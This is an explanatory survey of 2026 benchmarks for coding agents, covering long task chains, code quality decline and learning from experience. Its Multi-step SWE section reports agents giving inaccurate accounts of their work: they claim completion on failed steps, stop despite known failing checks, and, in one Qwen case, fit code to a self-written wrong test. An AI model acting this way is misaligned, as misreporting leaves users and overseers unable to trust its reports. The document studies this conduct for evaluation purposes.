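Epoch AI treats this precise specification as an advantage. The original program, documentation and examples give the agent enough information to succeed, so a failure can't be blamed on a vague request. Such precision suits a test of how much software a model can build, but it doesn't help predict how the model would do on work whose requirements nobody has written down.

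If the wholesaler's invoicing program were a MirrorCode target, the agent would soon discover the rounding rule and copy it exactly, but it couldn't learn about the old dispute or the second program from the original program's output. Rebuilding the whole program would therefore be little evidence that the agent could safely change the rounding.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) offers some evidence that this kind of work is still difficult. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, finds in practice that models have trouble inferring what users want and respecting unstated constraints. Its benchmark grades changes to existing projects against the standards a maintainer would apply before merging them. In October, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, which is a weighted score rather than the share of tasks solved. Because the tasks were also designed to be hard, we can't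 infer from this score how much of the difficulty comes from the missing reference.

The other main objection is that a model may remember the target program, since MirrorCode's targets are open source and their code was probably in the training data. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs of memorisation. Models rebuilt several that showed no such signs, and failed on some that did. The designers conclude that memorisation did not dominate the results, though they can't rule out that it helped. They expect the same abilities to carry over to unfamiliar code.

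The successes on programs that passed the screen are stronger evidence than the failures on remembered programs. Those failures are harder to interpret because a famous program may be both well represented in the training data and very large, so a model could benefit from what it remembers and still not finish. Requiring a version in Ada makes it harder to recite code originally written in another language, but a model could still reuse a remembered design. The designers also keep three targets private, which stops developers from training on those tasks. A stricter test would use large programs that nobody had published before the models' training ended and compare the results with those for public programs of similar size and difficulty.

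## Building on one's own earlier code: Multi-step SWE and related tests

A MirrorCode run ends when the agent submits its program, so it doesn't test whether the code would be easy to change later. Software in daily use keeps changing, and someone who asks an agent for one feature will probably ask for another. Several benchmarks from 2026 imitate this with chains of requests, each starting from the code the agent produced for the previous one. The agent has to work with its earlier decisions, including poor ones that passed every test at the time.

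### How an early choice makes a later request hard

In an invented example, a bicycle-hire shop asks an agent for a program that records hires and charges £4 an hour. Every bicycle comes back the day it is hired. The agent keeps each day's hires in a separate file and stores times as minutes past midnight, so half past ten is 630. It calculates the charge from the difference between the start and end times, and all the tests pass.

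The shop then asks for a report on how many bicycles were out at each hour of a given day. The agent writes a loop that reads the day's file and counts, for each hour, the hires that had started but not yet ended. The tests for this step pass too, but two parts of the program now depend on the same way of storing time.

The third request is to let customers keep a bicycle for up to a week. Suppose a customer takes one at 5 p.m. on Friday and returns it 65 hours later, at 10 a.m. on Monday. The stored times are 1020 and 600, so the program calculates minus seven hours and charges minus £28. Adding 24 hours whenever the end is smaller than the start gives 17 hours, which would be right only if the customer had returned the bicycle on Saturday. This patch also does nothing for a hire from 5 p.m. on Friday to 6 p.m. on Saturday, for which the program charges one hour instead of 25.

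To repair this properly, the agent has to add dates to the records, change how the program divides hires between files, and rewrite both the charge and the report. If the agent had stored full dates and times from the start, the charge would have needed no change and the report only a small one. A benchmark that stopped after the first request would have given both designs the same score.

### Long chains of large requests

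*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) contains 69 chains of 5 to 15 steps, for a total of 574 steps. Each step is a complete request with a budget of two to four hours, and the median chain allows 16 hours of work. About half of the chains start from an empty or skeleton folder, and the rest start from an existing open-source codebase. The table lists the four kinds of work and the share of attempts at each that completed a whole chain.

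| Kind of work | Chains | Example | All nine models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | 18 | Speed up the cryptography library BoringSSL, one group of routines per step | 15.0% | Claude Fable 5.1, 45.8% |
| Migration | 13 | Move a web application from version 4.0 of the Rails framework to 8.1 | 13.9% | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, 19.2% |
| Feature implementation | 18 | Build a client for the Tor anonymity network over 12 releases | 5.1% | Claude Opus 5.5, 12.5% |
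| Version upgrade | 20 | Write an interpreter for the Lua programming language, then take it from version 5.1 to 5.5 | 2.9% | Claude Opus 5.5, 8.8% |

The Lua chain contains a real counterpart to the bicycle shop's dates. Lua 5.3 introduced a separate integer type, which changes the results of some calculations. An interpreter designed around a single number type can pass the first two steps, but the third will probably require changes wherever it calculates with, compares or prints numbers.

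Hidden tests grade every step in a separate environment. Wherever possible, they come from the same published material as the instructions, such as a language's official test suite. This should reduce the mismatches between tests and instructions that OpenAI found in SWE-bench. Most also recheck behaviour from earlier steps. A step earns one point if all its tests pass and zero otherwise, and an attempt solves the chain only if it earns every point. The agent can continue after a failed step and may repair the fault later, but it can no longer solve the chain.

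Optimisation steps must produce correct output and run faster than the benchmark's reference solution. Zeng and colleagues found that 88% of failed optimisation steps produced correct output but were too slow. A failed optimisation step therefore often leaves usable code, unlike a failure in the other three kinds of work.

Each of nine models attempted every chain four times. Claude Opus 5.5 solved the whole chain in 18.5% of its attempts and Claude Fable 5.1 in 17.8%, a difference too small to rank them. Grok 4.7 came last with 1.4%. All nine models failed every attempt at 38 of the chains, including 16 of the 20 version upgrades. Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of individual steps, so it completed many steps in chains it did not solve.

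### Stopping early with the work unfinished

The agents seldom ran out of time. Only 12% of failed steps ended within five minutes of the limit, and for six of the nine models, the median failed step ended with 77 to 93 minutes left. Zeng and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 classify the agents' closing messages from 2,157 steps, without telling it which model had written them or whether the step had passed. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem. In another 26%, it named a failing check or a missing feature but stopped anyway, typically with more than an hour left.

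An agent's claim that it had finished a step was a poor guide to whether the step had succeeded. When an agent reported finishing and named no shortcoming, the step still failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps. Opus 5.5's reports were more informative. Its steps failed 26% of the time after such a report, compared with 43% overall.

Agents usually stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. If an agent misreads a specification and writes tests based on that reading, code with the same mistake will pass them. In one mail-server run, Qwen 3.8 Max reversed the order of two items in a command to match a test it had written, although the published standard in its folder gave the correct order. In successful runs, agents more often checked their work against something independent. On a chain about encrypted connections, Opus 5.5 in one run built an outside test program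 called BoGo and fixed the faults it exposed, while Gemini 4 Argon, in a run that failed the same step, had tested against only one existing program.

For the same model and step, passing and failing sessions lasted about equally long. This doesn't mean that extra time is useless, because most failing agents didn't use all the time they had.

### The arithmetic of compounding

All-or-nothing scoring explains part of the low solve rate, as it does on SWE-EVO and MirrorCode. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes all ten steps of a task only about 35% of the time, if the steps are independent (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). At 99% per step, it completes all ten about 90% of the time.

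Real steps are not independent, as the results for Opus 5.5 show. If they were, a 56.8% chance of success at each step would mean completing a chain of eight steps, the median length, about 1% of the time, and a chain of five steps only 6% of the time. The actual completion rate was 18.5%, so successes must have been concentrated in certain chains and attempts.

Across all models, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a passed step, but only 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. Differences in difficulty between chains could produce such a gap even if bad code from one step did nothing to harm the next. If every step had a 90% chance of success in half of the chains and a 10% chance in the other half, regardless of earlier code, agents would pass 82% of steps after a success and 18% after a failure, because a success suggests that the chain is an easy one. Differences between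 strong and weak models would have the same effect.

Earlier code could also affect later steps in two ways. An uncorrected fault can make the model fail a later step that rechecks the same behaviour. Code that passes every test can still be badly organised, like the bicycle program before its third request, and make the next change harder than necessary.

In one chain, agents reimplement a tool for running Ethereum transactions over 14 steps that follow successive changes to the blockchain's rules. Of the 36 attempts, 15 passed the first step and 15 passed the seventh, with little variation in between. The number fell to between three and six over the last three steps, which introduced new cryptographic operations among other things. If working code had been getting steadily harder to extend, the number would probably have fallen over the first seven steps. The later drop might come from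 harder requirements, accumulated problems or both. At least three attempts passed the last step after failing the one before, so failing one step did not always prevent success on the next.

To separate the explanations, researchers would need to give an agent the same step with different starting code. For the bicycle shop's third request, some runs could start from a correct reference program written by the benchmark's designers, and others from the agent's own program, provided it had passed all the earlier tests. Equal success rates would mean that the agent's code does no harm as long as it works, and that chains fail because the chance of failure compounds over the steps and faults go uncorrected. A lower success rate on the agent's own code would be evidence that its design makes later work harder. Separate runs that start from programs with known faults would show how much those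 faults lower the success rate.

The comparison would have to use the same step and the same model, because attempts that have passed every earlier step come disproportionately from easier chains and stronger models. Zeng and colleagues have not run the version with reference solutions and list it as future work.

### The same work, isolated and continuous

An earlier benchmark does include such a comparison, though with older models. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), first called EvoClaw, contains 98 milestones reconstructed from the histories of seven open-source projects. Each milestone is a group of related changes that together achieve one purpose. In the continuous setting, an agent works through a project's milestones on its own accumulating code, and a new milestone becomes available once the agent has submitted those it depends on. In the isolated setting, the agent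 starts each milestone from the project's real code, with all the earlier work done properly.

The benchmark gives partial credit by combining two measures. Recall is the share of the tests for new behaviour that the agent gets to pass. Precision compares the tests it fixes with the ones it breaks:

recall = fixed / required

precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1)

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

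If a milestone requires 20 tests and the agent fixes 16 while breaking four others, its recall is 80%, its precision is 81% and its score is 80%. A separate measure, the resolve rate, counts only milestones where every test passes.

Scores exceeded 80% in the isolated setting, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in the continuous setting with only 38.0%. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest continuous resolve rate, at 13.4%. The largest drop was on scikit-learn, a machine learning library, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% in the isolated setting and 21.1% in the continuous one.

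This drop must come from something that carried over from earlier milestones and lowered the later scores. Independent failures wouldn't compound to produce it, because the score is an average over milestones. If each of ten independent milestones has an expected score of 80%, the expected average is also 80%.

Recall kept growing almost steadily as the agents worked, while precision levelled off. The agents could still add features, but they broke old behaviour faster than they repaired it. The post *EvoClaw* (Deng and Chen) extends the fitted curve for Opus 4.6 and predicts that its score will stop rising at roughly 45%. The prediction covers only one early-2026 model and assumes that the curve keeps its shape beyond the data.

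The size of the drop also depends heavily on the scoring. An average milestone has 17 tests for new behaviour and 6,218 for old, and a single mistake in widely used code can break hundreds of old tests at once. An agent that fixed all 17 new tests but broke 170 old ones would have a recall of 100%, a precision of about 10% and a score of 17%. The isolated runs were scored the same way, so the scoring can't account for the whole drop, but it magnifies the effect of each uncorrected fault.

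Another possible cause is that the tests came from the original projects. An agent's version can reasonably diverge from the original until those tests no longer suit it. *StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason for not building long chains out of old pull requests. The continuous agents, unlike the isolated ones, also had long records of earlier work to manage, so some of the drop may have come from the long context rather than the code.

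In *Beyond Isolated Tasks*, Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues (2026) found a smaller difference with chains of dependent pull requests, where isolated tests overestimated the agents' abilities by up to 20 percentage points. Their benchmark, SWE-STEP, has 168 chains made from 963 pull requests in six Python repositories. The chains average fewer than six pull requests, compared with 14 milestones per project in SWE-Milestone, so errors had less time to accumulate. Both benchmarks give good reason to think that an agent's earlier work makes its later work harder, but they don't establish how large a drop to expect.

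### Code that works but gets worse

Poor design is harder to measure than broken tests. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) tried to measure it in *SlopCodeBench*, using 36 problems with 196 steps in total. In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files for text. Later, the agent has to make the tool support other programming languages, search by code structure, and correct what it finds. An agent that builds the rules of Python into every part of the first version will have to rewrite much of it.

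The instructions describe only what the program should do, so the agent is free to organise the code as it likes. After each step, the researchers measure two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful writing. Structural erosion is the share of the program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. (A function is a named block of code that does one job.)

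The erosion measure starts from cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function. This number goes up by one with each simple "if". The researchers multiply it by the square root of the function's length in lines to get the function's mass:

mass = complexity × √lines

Erosion is the mass of all functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the mass of all functions.

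Suppose a program has one 100-line function with a complexity of 12 and eight 16-line functions, each with a complexity of 3. The large function has a mass of 120, and the small ones have 12 each, for a total of 96. Erosion is therefore 120/216, or 56%. If an agent handles the next request by adding five branches and 44 lines to the large function, its mass rises to 204 and erosion rises to 68%. The program may still work correctly, but the next person to change that function has more paths to understand.

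Erosion increased in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps. Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 human-maintained Python repositories. Erosion averaged 0.34 in the human code and 0.68 in the agents' code, and verbosity averaged 0.19 and 0.44. Human code also got worse, but less often and more slowly, with erosion rising in 53% of the repositories. The comparison of speeds is a little unfair to the agents, because each of their steps added a feature to a small new program, while a human change might be a tiny correction to a large one.

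*Beyond Isolated Tasks* describes a similar pattern in existing repositories. Even when the agents' code passed its tests, it added more complexity than human developers' code did, and more technical debt, which is the future work that a quick solution creates.

But it isn't clear that this untidiness caused the agents' failures. No agent completed any of the 36 SlopCodeBench problems. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of steps, or 28.1% when tests from earlier steps were excluded. A prompt warning against wordy and overcomplicated code cut GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of steps where it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Across the three models given this prompt, that share fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points.

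If erosion were the main obstacle, cleaner code should have passed more tests. The problems have only three to eight steps, which may be too few for tidy code to help, and the prompt may have distracted the agents from correctness. Still, this experiment is a reason to treat poor code quality as a separate problem from failed tests for now. It matters either way, because someone has to read and maintain the code.

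### Why products can improve so quickly

Compounding also means that a small improvement in reliability can greatly lengthen the chain of work a model completes. In StaminaBench, an agent builds a small web service and then makes up to 100 rounds of changes, stopping at the first round it can't get right. Without seeing test results, the seven open-weight models tested (models that anyone can download) lasted no more than about six rounds on average. When the agents could see which tests had failed and try each round up to two more times, some lasted as much as 12 times longer.

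If rounds are independent, a model that succeeds in 83% of them lasts five rounds on average before failing. To last 60, it needs to succeed in about 98%. A much longer chain can therefore come from catching a modest number of mistakes, and doesn't have to mean that an agent has learned to design software for the long term. Sobal and colleagues also found that the strongest models lasted up to six times longer in their best harness than in their worst.

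The same arithmetic helps explain the more encouraging results in *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026). The benchmark comes from Replit, which sells an agent-based service for building software and uses the results to choose its models. Agents build 17 web products modelled on widely used software, over 241 feature requests, about 14 per product. Another agent then operates each finished product through a browser and carries out a set of test plans, each checking something a user might do. There are 544 plans, an average of 32 per product, and a build succeeds only if it passes every plan for that product.

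The three strongest of the nine models passed up to 98% of test plans, but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. Compounding would produce much of this difference. If each of 32 independent plans had a 98% chance of passing, all 32 would pass 52% of the time. The actual figure is somewhat higher, probably because failures cluster in certain builds.

Catasta also reports that, over three releases of one model family, the success rate on the eight public products rose from 3% to 53%, while the cost per build fell by more than half. For a product with 32 independent plans, raising the success rate on each plan from about 90% to 98% would be enough to produce that change. The improvement matters a great deal to customers, but it could come from making about a fifth as many mistakes on the same work rather than from a new ability.

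ViBench 2.0 and Multi-step SWE both appeared in November 2026. The best success rate is 65% on ViBench 2.0 and 18.5% on Multi-step SWE. Some of the gap must come from when the work is graded. ViBench graders see only the finished product, so an agent that breaks something at the third request and repairs it at the ninth loses nothing. In Multi-step SWE, the same fault would prevent the agent from solving the chain. The tasks also differ. ViBench products resemble familiar websites and must work for someone using a browser, while a Multi-step SWE chain may require an exact reimplementation of a programming language, or code that runs faster than an expert's.

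The success rate from ViBench is therefore more useful to someone who wants an ordinary web product and can test it before release. Multi-step SWE better matches the situation of a company whose customers depend on every intermediate version. Neither benchmark has a published comparison with isolated steps, so it's unclear how much of the damage seen in SWE-Milestone remains with the models of late 2026. Scores on ViBench have risen quickly, so the older figures may no longer hold.

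### What an agent carries forward besides code

An agent may also carry some experience from one request to the next. SlopCodeBench removes the earlier conversation and keeps only the files. Most Multi-step SWE chains ask the agent to keep a handoff note among its files for anything a later step will need. SWE-Milestone agents work in long sessions, with compaction when needed.

SWE-Milestone agents seem to have benefited from this experience for a while, judging by the number of actions they took. At the start of a project, they took slightly more actions than agents doing the same milestones in isolation. Around the middle, they took about 17% fewer, which Deng and colleagues attribute to the agents' familiarity with the codebase. Near the end, they again took more as they tried to repair accumulated faults. The agents may also have taken fewer actions because they checked their work less,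 so the drop alone doesn't prove that they learned.

The benchmark can't measure how much this experience improved the results, because the continuous and isolated agents started from different code. Measuring the gain would require comparing stateful and stateless runs that start each request from the same code.

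## Learning from one task to the next: Continual Learning Bench

In June 2026, Asawa and colleagues released Continual Learning Bench. Its coding part compares stateful runs, in which the system keeps a memory of earlier bug reports, with stateless runs, in which it doesn't. Both runs start each report from a fresh copy of the project developers' own files, so a consistent difference between them must come from that memory.

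The benchmark has 301 tasks in six sequences. The tasks in each sequence share some structure that nobody tells the system about, such as the layout of a codebase or the habits of an opponent. Working out this structure should make the later tasks easier. Asawa and colleagues accepted a sequence only if systems started well below the maximum score and the early tasks revealed something useful for later ones. They also had two or three specialists in each field check that the tasks were realistic.

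### Nineteen bug reports from two projects

The coding sequence uses 19 real issues from the pool gathered for SWE-bench. Nine come from tablib, a Python library for tabular data, and ten from tenacity, which retries failed operations. Asawa and colleagues kept only issues with a substantial description and a fix of 8 to 300 lines. For each project, they then took the most recent run of issues that fell within a year, so that the code would not change too much between issues.

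In one tablib issue, the library accepted a list of column headings whose length didn't match the number of columns, and corrupted the data. An agent with no memory has to find the main code in `tablib/core.py` and the relevant tests in `tests/test_core.py`, then work out how to run the tests. An agent that remembers three earlier tablib issues could go straight to the right file. After the ninth issue, the sequence switches to tenacity, where those file names are useless but general debugging habits still help.

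The agent has 40 steps per issue, each of them one command, and hidden tests check its fix. Its reward is

r = 1 − (steps used − 1) / 40

if the fix works, and zero if it doesn't. A correct fix submitted at step 21 earns 0.50, and one submitted at step 11 earns 0.75. Counting steps gives experienced agents room to show an improvement even on issues they would have solved anyway.

The other five sequences cover very different work. In one, the system answers 40 questions about a product-review database that has cryptic column names and lists prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. Halfway through, a migration changes some of the tables, so part of what the system has learned becomes wrong. In another, the system works through 90 radio scans and has to remember transmitters that have gone silent. A third has 12 rounds of sales forecasts for a furniture retailer,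 in which the system sees one shop's figures at a time. A fourth has 120 hands of poker against opponents with fixed strategies, one of whom calls every bet. In the last, the system estimates survival rates for a fictional disease from a series of medical studies that name and measure things differently. It gets no feedback on these estimates, whereas in the other sequences it can usually see how well it did.

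### How to calculate gain

Gains (stateful minus stateless reward) are on different scales in different sequences, so Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the room the system had to improve:

normalised gain = (stateful − stateless) / (maximum − stateless)

Suppose a system averages 0.40 in the stateless run and 0.55 in the stateful run, and the maximum is 1.00. It gains 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, so its normalised gain is 25%. A stronger system that goes from 0.80 to 0.87 gains only 0.07, but out of a possible 0.20, so its normalised gain is 35%.

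A rising score doesn't prove that a system is learning, because the later tasks may be easier. If a system scores 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on three successive issues, and gets the same scores without memory of the earlier issues, its gain is zero. A system can also be learning while its score stays flat. If the issues get harder, it might score 0.5, 0.35 and 0.2 without memory but 0.5 on all three with it, because its experience makes up for the added difficulty.

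Gain can also mislead when read without the reward. In the medical sequence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain of the 12 systems tested but still had the lowest reward, because its stateless run had scored so poorly.

### Where the systems learned

The best system overall was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its entire history in the context window, with an average normalised gain of 25.4%. The table shows its gain on each sequence alongside the median for all 12 systems, both calculated from the published totals.

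| Sequence | Tasks | Best overall system | Median of 12 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales forecasts | 12 | 71% | 55% |
| Database questions | 40 | 25% | 22% |
| Radio scans | 90 | 24% | 19% |
| Codebase | 19 | 23% | 6% |
| Medical studies | 20 | 7% | −2% |
| Poker | 120 | 3% | 0% |

The sales forecasts account for nearly half of the 25.4%. Without them, the best system's average would be about 16%. The retailer discards its old records, so a system with no memory has one shop's figures for one year, while a system that saved earlier files has several years of figures from all three shops. Much of the forecasting gain may therefore come from keeping data rather than understanding it better.

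The best overall system gained 23% on the codebase, close to its gains on the database and the radio scans, although Asawa and colleagues describe the codebase gain as minimal. Most other systems gained very little on the codebase. The median gain was about 0.04 per issue, worth one or two steps out of 40, and four of the 12 systems did worse with experience than without it.

The codebase figures are also noisy. Each system ran the sequence five times with memory (Codex only once) but only once without it, and the published margins of error leave out the uncertainty in the stateless run. GPT-5.4's stateless total for the 19 issues ranged from 8.1 to 10.0 depending on the memory system it was paired with. That spread may come partly from differences between the harnesses, but it is larger than most of the gains, so the ranking of systems on this sequence means little.

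### Full history against dedicated memory

Five of the systems used GPT-5.4, which lets readers compare ways of keeping experience without also comparing models. The second set of gains below comes from the leaderboard as Asawa and colleagues had updated it by late November.

| Method with GPT-5.4 | What it keeps | Gain, paper | Gain, leaderboard | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | The whole record, as long as it fits | 20.1% | 18.9% | $18 |
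| Mem0 | Extracted facts, of which it retrieves the ten most relevant | 20.2% | 22.4% | $18 |
| Codex | One long session with compaction | 14.6% | 12.0% | $27 |
| ACE | A playbook that it revises after each task | 8.6% | 7.7% | $63 |
| Notepad | Notes that the model writes for itself | 7.8% | 15.6% | $14 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain full-context learning beats dedicated memory systems. Their results support this for ACE, which cost more than three times as much as full context and gained less than half as much. They don't support it for Mem0, which matched full context on gain in the paper and was slightly ahead on the leaderboard, although full context had a higher reward. On the codebase, ACE and Mem0 had the two highest rewards of all 12 systems. A fairer conclusion is that nobody has yet shown that a dedicated memory system is worth the extra effort when the full record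 fits in the context window.

The leaderboard still had the same 12 systems in November, and the newest model on it was Claude Opus 4.7, from April. Asawa and colleagues did not test any method that changes a model's weights, though they hope others will submit some. The results therefore show how well models from early 2026 learned from text, but they don't show whether training on each task as it arrives would work better.

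### Adapting quickly and holding on

A learner has to take in new information without losing what it already knew. Researchers call the first ability plasticity and the second stability. To measure them separately, Asawa and colleagues use the points where a sequence changes, such as a new opponent in poker. On the first task after a change, a system has only its older experience to go on, so they count any gain there as stability. They count gains on all later tasks in the block as plasticity:

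stability = share of first tasks × average gain on them / (maximum − stateless)

plasticity = share of later tasks × average gain on them / (maximum − stateless)

Stability and plasticity add up to the normalised gain. Suppose the system that went from 0.40 to 0.55 worked through 20 tasks in four blocks of five, and gained 0.03 on the first task of each block and 0.18 on the others. Its stability is 0.2 × 0.03/0.60, or 1%, and its plasticity is 0.8 × 0.18/0.60, or 24%. This system adapts well within a block but carries almost none of what it learned into the next one.

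We can't compare the two terms directly, because there are always far fewer first tasks. If the same system had gained 0.15 on every task, its stability would still be only 5%. The run's opening task also counts towards stability, even though no system has any experience yet.

Full-context systems and Claude Code had the most plasticity, while Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the most stability. ACE and full-context GPT-5.4 had almost no stability, so nearly all their gain came from repeated exposure to the same block.

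Agents that could see the full record also tended to rely too much on the most recent task. In one sales run, an agent decided that its predictions for a king-size bed in New York had been too high, and forecast flat sales of 230 or so a year. The next round, it decided that forecast had been too low and predicted growth of about 16% a year, from 321 beds to 580. Several years of sales history should have kept its estimate steadier.

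Agents sometimes failed to use older experience at all. By the fifteenth medical task, one agent had seen three earlier studies that measured family history and other traits missing from the current one. It treated the patient groups defined by those traits as part of "a different study schema" and gave all 28 groups the same survival estimates.

### Newer models and the speed of the search

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared stateful and stateless runs on newer models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The agents wrote and tested machine learning programs, for example to forecast traffic, in sequences of three to five related problems, with half an hour for each problem.

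Experience made all five agents faster. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the best solution from an agent with memory was on average 24 points better, on a 100-point scale, than the best from an agent without it. By the end, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents still did better with memory. Agents using Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol chose final solutions that were slightly worse on average when they had memory. An agent that starts afresh can evidently rediscover most of what it needs in half an hour.

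Most of these comparisons come from a single pair of runs, so differences of about a point aren't meaningful. But a 24-point lead that fades is hard to attribute to chance. Qin and colleagues also gave agents notes from relevant tasks, notes from irrelevant tasks, or no notes. Relevant notes changed where the agents started and how they searched, but did not consistently improve their results.

The *Continual Learning Exam*, another recent test of learning from experience, divides each of 120 professional jobs into five levels, and an agent must pass one level to unlock the next. Claude Code with Opus 5 did best, passing 47.7% of levels and finishing all five in 23.3% of jobs. These scores come from stateful runs, so they may be low because the work is hard rather than because the agents failed to learn. Feedback and a second try raised completion by a median of 5.3 percentage points, but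 this gain measures how well an agent corrects a failed submission, not how much it benefits from earlier levels.

### Choosing which tasks come first

An agent can't reuse experience from one task if the next has nothing in common with it. Coding benchmarks have dealt with this in three ways.

The simplest approach is to take issues from one repository and put them in order. In *SWE-Bench-CL*, Joshi, Chowdhury and Uysal (2025) did this for eight repositories, using 273 issues from SWE-bench Verified. They sorted the issues by date and then put the easier ones first, so scores would tend to fall through a sequence even if an agent was learning. Their measure of transfer allows for this by comparing each result with the agent's result on the same issue without experience, which is much the same as gain. To detect forgetting, they also propose that the agent retry every earlier issue after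 each new one, which comes to 1,275 attempts in a sequence of 50 issues.

The pilot by Joshi and colleagues produced no usable results. Pass rates were mostly below 8.5%, and agents with memory did about as well as agents without it or slightly worse. The testing software had been built for a different version of the dataset and kept failing, which also filled the agents' memories with failed attempts. Joshi and colleagues described the main experiments as future work.

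They found that issues from the same project may have little in common. They scored how similar the wording of the developers' fixes was, from 0 to 1, and only one pair scored above 0.4. In another experiment, they added an unrelated issue and its fix to the prompt before the issue the model had to solve, and the model's answer changed considerably. The new answer wasn't necessarily worse, but the change is a reason to be careful about what a memory system adds to a prompt.

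*SWE Context Bench* uses only issues with a known connection. It starts with 1,100 tasks from existing benchmarks and adds 376 others that developers had linked to them, for example by mentioning one issue in the discussion of another. An agent attempts the original tasks first and can then use its records of those attempts when it works on the related ones. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4.5's results on a subset of 99 related tasks.

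| Experience available | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 26.3% |
| Full record of the related task, chosen by the researchers | 27.3% |
| Short summary of the related task, chosen by the researchers | 34.3% |
| All full records, agent chooses | 26.3% |
| All short summaries, agent chooses | 22.2% |

The agent solved eight more tasks when it was given the right summary, and four fewer when it chose freely among summaries. Agents that chose their own found the related summary only about a third of the time. On the full set of 376 tasks, the right summary raised the solve rate of all five models tested by one to five percentage points, and all five used fewer tool calls.

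This is weaker evidence of learning than it seems, because some of the pairs are very close. In at least 113 of the 376 pairs, the same pull request resolved both issues, so a good summary of one could nearly give away the answer to the other. However, the earlier attempts were not always correct, and about two-thirds of the tasks remained unsolved even with the summaries.

Dedicated memory systems had mixed results on the same 99 tasks. Supermemory reached 30.3% and OpenViking 29.2%, but Mem0 reached only 24.2%, less than the agent scored with no memory. The content of the notes may explain part of the difference. For one Django bug, Mem0 had stored roughly that a form could show duplicate options. Another system, LangMem, had stored the cause, which was that a database query returned one row for every matching related record. The second note could help much more with a similar bug. *DreamBench-SWE*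 (2026) cites a better result on ordinary issues from Shen and colleagues, in which a memory organised by subtask raised success on SWE-bench Verified by 4.7 percentage points.

The third approach is to design the connections between tasks. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) built streams of coding, research and reasoning tasks in which later tasks can reuse partial solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones, and compared them with ordinary streams, which don't guarantee that such reuse is possible. The designed streams distinguished good memory designs from bad ones more clearly than the ordinary streams, which barely did so. Memory often helped little, and sometimes did harm, on ordinary streams and on new tasks outside the streams.

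| Benchmark | How it orders tasks | What it measures | What it found about reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench-CL | By date, then from easy to hard, within each repository | Transfer to later issues and forgetting of earlier ones | No reliable result |
| SWE Context Bench | Each task follows one that developers had linked to it | Solve rate, time and cost with different forms of experience | The right short summary helps, but agents often choose the wrong one |
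| AgentCL | Later tasks can reuse parts of earlier ones by design | Gains from different memory designs | Designs differ clearly only when there is something to reuse |

If tasks are related only by chance, a small gain is weak evidence about the learner's ability. The codebase sequence in Continual Learning Bench is the most similar to SWE-Bench-CL in this respect. Its issues come from the same project and period, but nobody has shown that solving one makes the next much easier.

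### Is a codebase a form of memory?

In the February 2026 podcast episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Dwarkesh Patel argued with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about whether AI models need to learn on the job. Patel gave the example of his video editors, who spend months learning his tastes and those of his audience. A model can pick clips from a transcript reasonably well, but he can't help it improve over time as he would an employee.

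Amodei replied that this had not held back coding agents. He said unfamiliarity with the codebase does not rank high among the complaints he sees about Claude Code. Patel thought coding was a special case, because a codebase is a written memory outside the model and most jobs have nothing like it. He believed this was why coding had advanced so quickly.

Amodei took this as support for his own position. If a model can read the code and then do what a new employee needs six months to learn, "the model just did it in the context", and it didn't need a separate ability to learn on the job. He thought a model could eventually learn video editing this way too, by reading past interviews, the edit history and audience comments, and by asking the staff questions. He described in-context learning as somewhat weaker and shorter-lived than human learning on the job, but thought that, together with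 what models learn in training, it might be enough for most economically valuable work. He also thought there was a good chance that developers would solve continual learning within a year or two.

The two agree that a codebase contains much of what a programmer needs to know. They disagree about how many other jobs have an equally good written record, or could have one if somebody made the effort. *implications of continual learning for llm agents* takes a position between them. It treats continual learning as a matter of degree, counts the notes that coding agents already keep in files as an early form of it, and argues that major advances may not need a breakthrough.

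Amodei's evidence was his own impression of what customers and staff complain about, and he sells the product in question. Even within software, his argument applies only to what the agent can find in the code or thinks to ask about. It would not apply to something like the wholesaler's dispute over rounding, which nobody wrote down.

### How well models use very long contexts

Amodei's argument also depends on how much text a model can read and still use. He mentioned a context window of a million tokens, which a person might need days or weeks to read. At roughly ten tokens a line, the 438,000 lines of an average SWE-bench codebase come to more than four million tokens, too many to fit in that window.

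Patel objected that models seem to get worse at considering their whole context when it gets very long. Amodei answered that this can happen when a developer trains a model on short contexts and then serves it with longer ones. He called it an engineering problem rather than a research problem, but gave no measurements.

The results from *SWE Context Bench* suggest that a record of earlier work helps an agent less when it is long. A full record of an earlier task averaged about 25,600 tokens, and its summary, the record's closing paragraph, averaged 217. Although the full record contained everything in the summary, it helped the agent solve only one more task out of 99, while the summary alone helped it solve eight more. The full record also included wrong turns that the agent corrected only later, and these may have done more harm than the length.

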